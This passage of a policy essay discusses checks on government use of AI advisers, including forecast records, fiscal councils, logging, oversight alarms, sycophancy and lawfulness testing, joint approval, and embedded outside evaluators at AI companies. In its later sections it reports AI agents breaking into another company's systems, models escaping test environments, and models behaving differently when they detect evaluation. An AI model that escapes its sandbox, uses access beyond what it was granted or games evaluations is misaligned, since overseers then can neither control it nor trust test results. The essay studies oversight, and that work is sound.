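An AI adviser's scored forecasts might persuade a leader to trust it, but in Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier experiments, people trusted a model less after seeing its mistakes. Publishing the scores may affect the people around the leader more than the leader. A journalist with five years of scores can ask a minister why she overruled the better forecaster. Someone other than the AI's maker should choose the forecasting questions, because the maker could build an impressive record by choosing easy ones.

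Fiscal councils, independent bodies that check a government's budget figures, are an existing arrangement of this kind that relies on human forecasters. George Osborne created Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, giving up the chancellor's control of the official economic forecasts. He said this would make life harder for him and for future chancellors, and was meant to. The OBR publishes an annual evaluation of its forecasting errors.

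Chile's finance ministry plans the budget using a long-run copper price estimated by an independent panel of experts, an arrangement close to the one an AI oil forecaster would need. The economist Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official budget forecasts in a sample of 33 countries were too optimistic on average, but that Chile's were not. Roel Beetsma and colleagues similarly found in a 2018 study for the International Monetary Fund that European countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. However, governments that already cared about accuracy may have been more willing to set up such councils.

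In September 2022 Liz Truss's government in Britain announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which had offered to provide one. Government bond prices fell so sharply that the Bank of England intervened, and Truss announced her resignation the following month. The missing forecast made investors more nervous, though it was only one of several causes. A 2024 law requires the government to get an OBR assessment before announcing major tax or spending measures.

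Much of the punishment in this case came from lenders, but bond markets won't punish leaders for ignoring most AI warnings. For example, lenders wouldn't raise interest rates because a foreign minister ignored an AI's forecast of a coup.

Some European governments must also follow their fiscal council's assessment or explain publicly why they won't. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI by letting a minister overrule a forecast if she publishes her reasons. The reasons would show whether she was disputing the forecast or making a value judgement, which she is entitled to make. But officials can learn to write empty reasons, and a penalty for overrides could make them follow advice they think is wrong, as the blame example shows. It would make sense to require reasons only for large departures from forecasts with good records, and to publish how the overrides turned out, including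 those that did better than the AI's advice.

Legislatures and courts could also get their own AI advisers. Congress did something like this in 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office so that it could stop relying on the president's budget staff for figures. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends training lawmakers and judges to use AI, building tools for them, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. Vaintrob warns that if only some parts of government use AI well, they could gain power over the rest because they can handle more work.

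A second adviser makes it harder for a president to misreport what the first one said. It doesn't guarantee agreement. South Korea's politicians still disagreed after they all asked Gemini. An AI that works for Congress also can't check a military plan if the army won't share the data. If Congress and the president buy the same model, they may get the same mistakes.

### Logs, alarms and tests

Rules for AI that governments use for force or surveillance are also hard to enforce, because outsiders often can't see what the AI does. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data, that much of the work is secret, and that legislatures often lack the access and skills to check it. It proposes that American law require comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI and make them federal records. It argues that AI should be easier to audit than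 people, because AI can reason in writing and create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour.

In Britain, a minister's conversations with AI can become public. In March 2025, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain some of the questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Those questions were innocuous, but a minister who expects a more damaging disclosure may start using his own phone to avoid it.

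Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act requires those systems to log events automatically, but it exempts military and national security uses, where secret abuse could do the most harm. American law is less settled. Raskin and Garcia asked Trump about logging and auditing in a letter, MeriTalk reports, but they relied on the Presidential Records Act, which the Justice Department considers unconstitutional.

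Forethought also wants AI that detects something suspicious to automatically alert an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves secret intelligence surveillance. Unlike a refusal, an alarm doesn't stop a lawful operation. If the AI in the earlier example of 100,000 orders raised alarms instead of refusing, investigators would have to read about 1,100 reports to find 99 illegal orders, but no officer would have a reason to switch the system off during a mission. However, an alarm may arrive after the damage is done.

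Claude Gov's monitoring software already produces risk scores, though Anthropic can't see them. A law could require the Department to send the highest scores to an inspector general. The inspector general would have to be hard to fire, because otherwise they would have good reason to ignore the scores.

Before buying a model, a government agency could also test it for sycophancy, as Egorov and Sonin suggest, and reject it if its estimate of a tax cut's cost changes with the wishes the user states. To test for lawfulness, the agency could invent orders that range from clearly legal to flagrantly criminal, then count both the crimes the model helps with and the lawful orders it refuses. These counts would let buyers compare versions of law-following AI.

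Forethought considers current methods of measuring such qualities insufficient. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the test settings. Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, found in joint work with OpenAI that models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. After the purchase, a minister's aide could still instruct the system to flatter, so the agency would need to keep testing the system that the minister uses.

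### Requiring several people to approve

For the most serious uses of AI, namely weapons that a government could use against its domestic opponents, Forethought suggests requiring approval from several people and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command.

Requiring several people to approve an order only works if they are independent of the president. Suppose an illegal order needs three approvals and each approver decides separately. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, the order goes ahead 12.5% of the time. If the president has chosen all three for their loyalty and each has only a 10% chance of refusing, it goes ahead about 73% of the time. At least one approver should be someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge.

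American presidents, like Albania's prime minister with Diella, have accepted checks on their subordinates more readily than checks on themselves. The military requires two people to act together when handling or launching nuclear weapons, but the president can order their use without anyone else's approval. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a president uses nuclear weapons first, and none has passed.

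There seems to be no American law that fully enacts any of these four proposals, on logs, alarms, tests and joint approval. Forethought writes that democratic oversight of this kind is neither in place nor on track to happen. The closest rules cover only parts of what it wants:

| Proposal | Closest American rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs as public records | Existing federal and presidential records laws | No explicit duty to log all use of AI, and the government disputes the presidential law |
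| Tests before purchase | The 2025 order that models bought by agencies be truthful and neutral | Whether the model obeys the law |
| Approval by several people | A Pentagon directive under which several senior officials review certain autonomous weapons | Approval of each use, and any reviewer from outside the Department |

The Pentagon's leaders could rescind that directive at any time. Congress did include one limit on AI in its defence bill for 2025, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy is meant to keep machines from interfering with the president's orders, but it doesn't limit what the president can order.

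Forethought thinks the annual defence and intelligence bills are the best place for new rules, because Congress has to pass them. It also notes that scandals create opportunities for such rules. Congress created the secret surveillance court in 1978, after a Senate investigation exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies.

Any such rules need to be easy enough to follow that agencies keep to them in a crisis. Vaintrob warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, which is most likely when the safeguards matter most. Agencies would probably keep logging, since it runs in the background, but they would drop a rule requiring three approvers during a missile attack unless it made an exception for defence.

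### Do AI companies' leaders accept checks on themselves?

The people who run AI companies understand the technology, so their conduct is a useful test of whether leaders will keep to limits. They came under pressure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

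On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document committing the companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

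Anthropic has since gone further than the accord requires. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

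Anthropic didn't offer all of this readily. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR's terms are the best that Anthropic has given anyone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a lab should do this job.

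METR has at least shown it will publish conclusions a company won't like. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one type. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

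The assessors don't have employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

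Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve the individual assessors too. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But Apollo won an important protection. It can tell the public if OpenAI withholds evidence or won't confirm what an employee said, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

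Both companies gain from having the public believe that their models are safe, so the theory of self-binding predicts that they will accept some checks. It also explains why the checks are weak, since the companies can let a pilot expire and lose only some credibility. OpenAI had more to lose when it needed permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change its corporate structure. The attorneys general secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), including a duty for directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security.

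The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by then. It will be easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to tell whether the auditor could find anything the company wanted to hide.

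### Which measures need the leader's consent

Adjustable forecasts and sealed first estimates work only if the leader cooperates. Nobody can make a president, for example, write down an honest estimate before she reads the AI's.

Other measures don't need a leader's permission. A university can publish an AI's inflation forecasts alongside the finance ministry's, if the ministry publishes its own. Congress can buy AI for its committees, and courts can train judges to use it. A state attorney general can demand concessions from an AI company that needs something from the state, whatever its chief executive thinks.

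Laws requiring logs, alarms, tests and approvals fall in between. An American president can veto them, though Congress can override her with two-thirds of both chambers. If Congress puts a logging rule in the defence bill, she can block it only by vetoing the whole bill. She can still obstruct a law after it passes, because her officials would install the software and decide what counts as secret. A law requiring several people to approve her military orders would probably be challenged in court, because the constitution makes her commander-in-chief. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority can usually stop these laws from passing.

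Leaders may be more willing to accept a limit that will mostly bind somebody else. A president in her last year could sign a logging law she would have vetoed in her first, especially if she expects to lose the election to a rival she doesn't trust.
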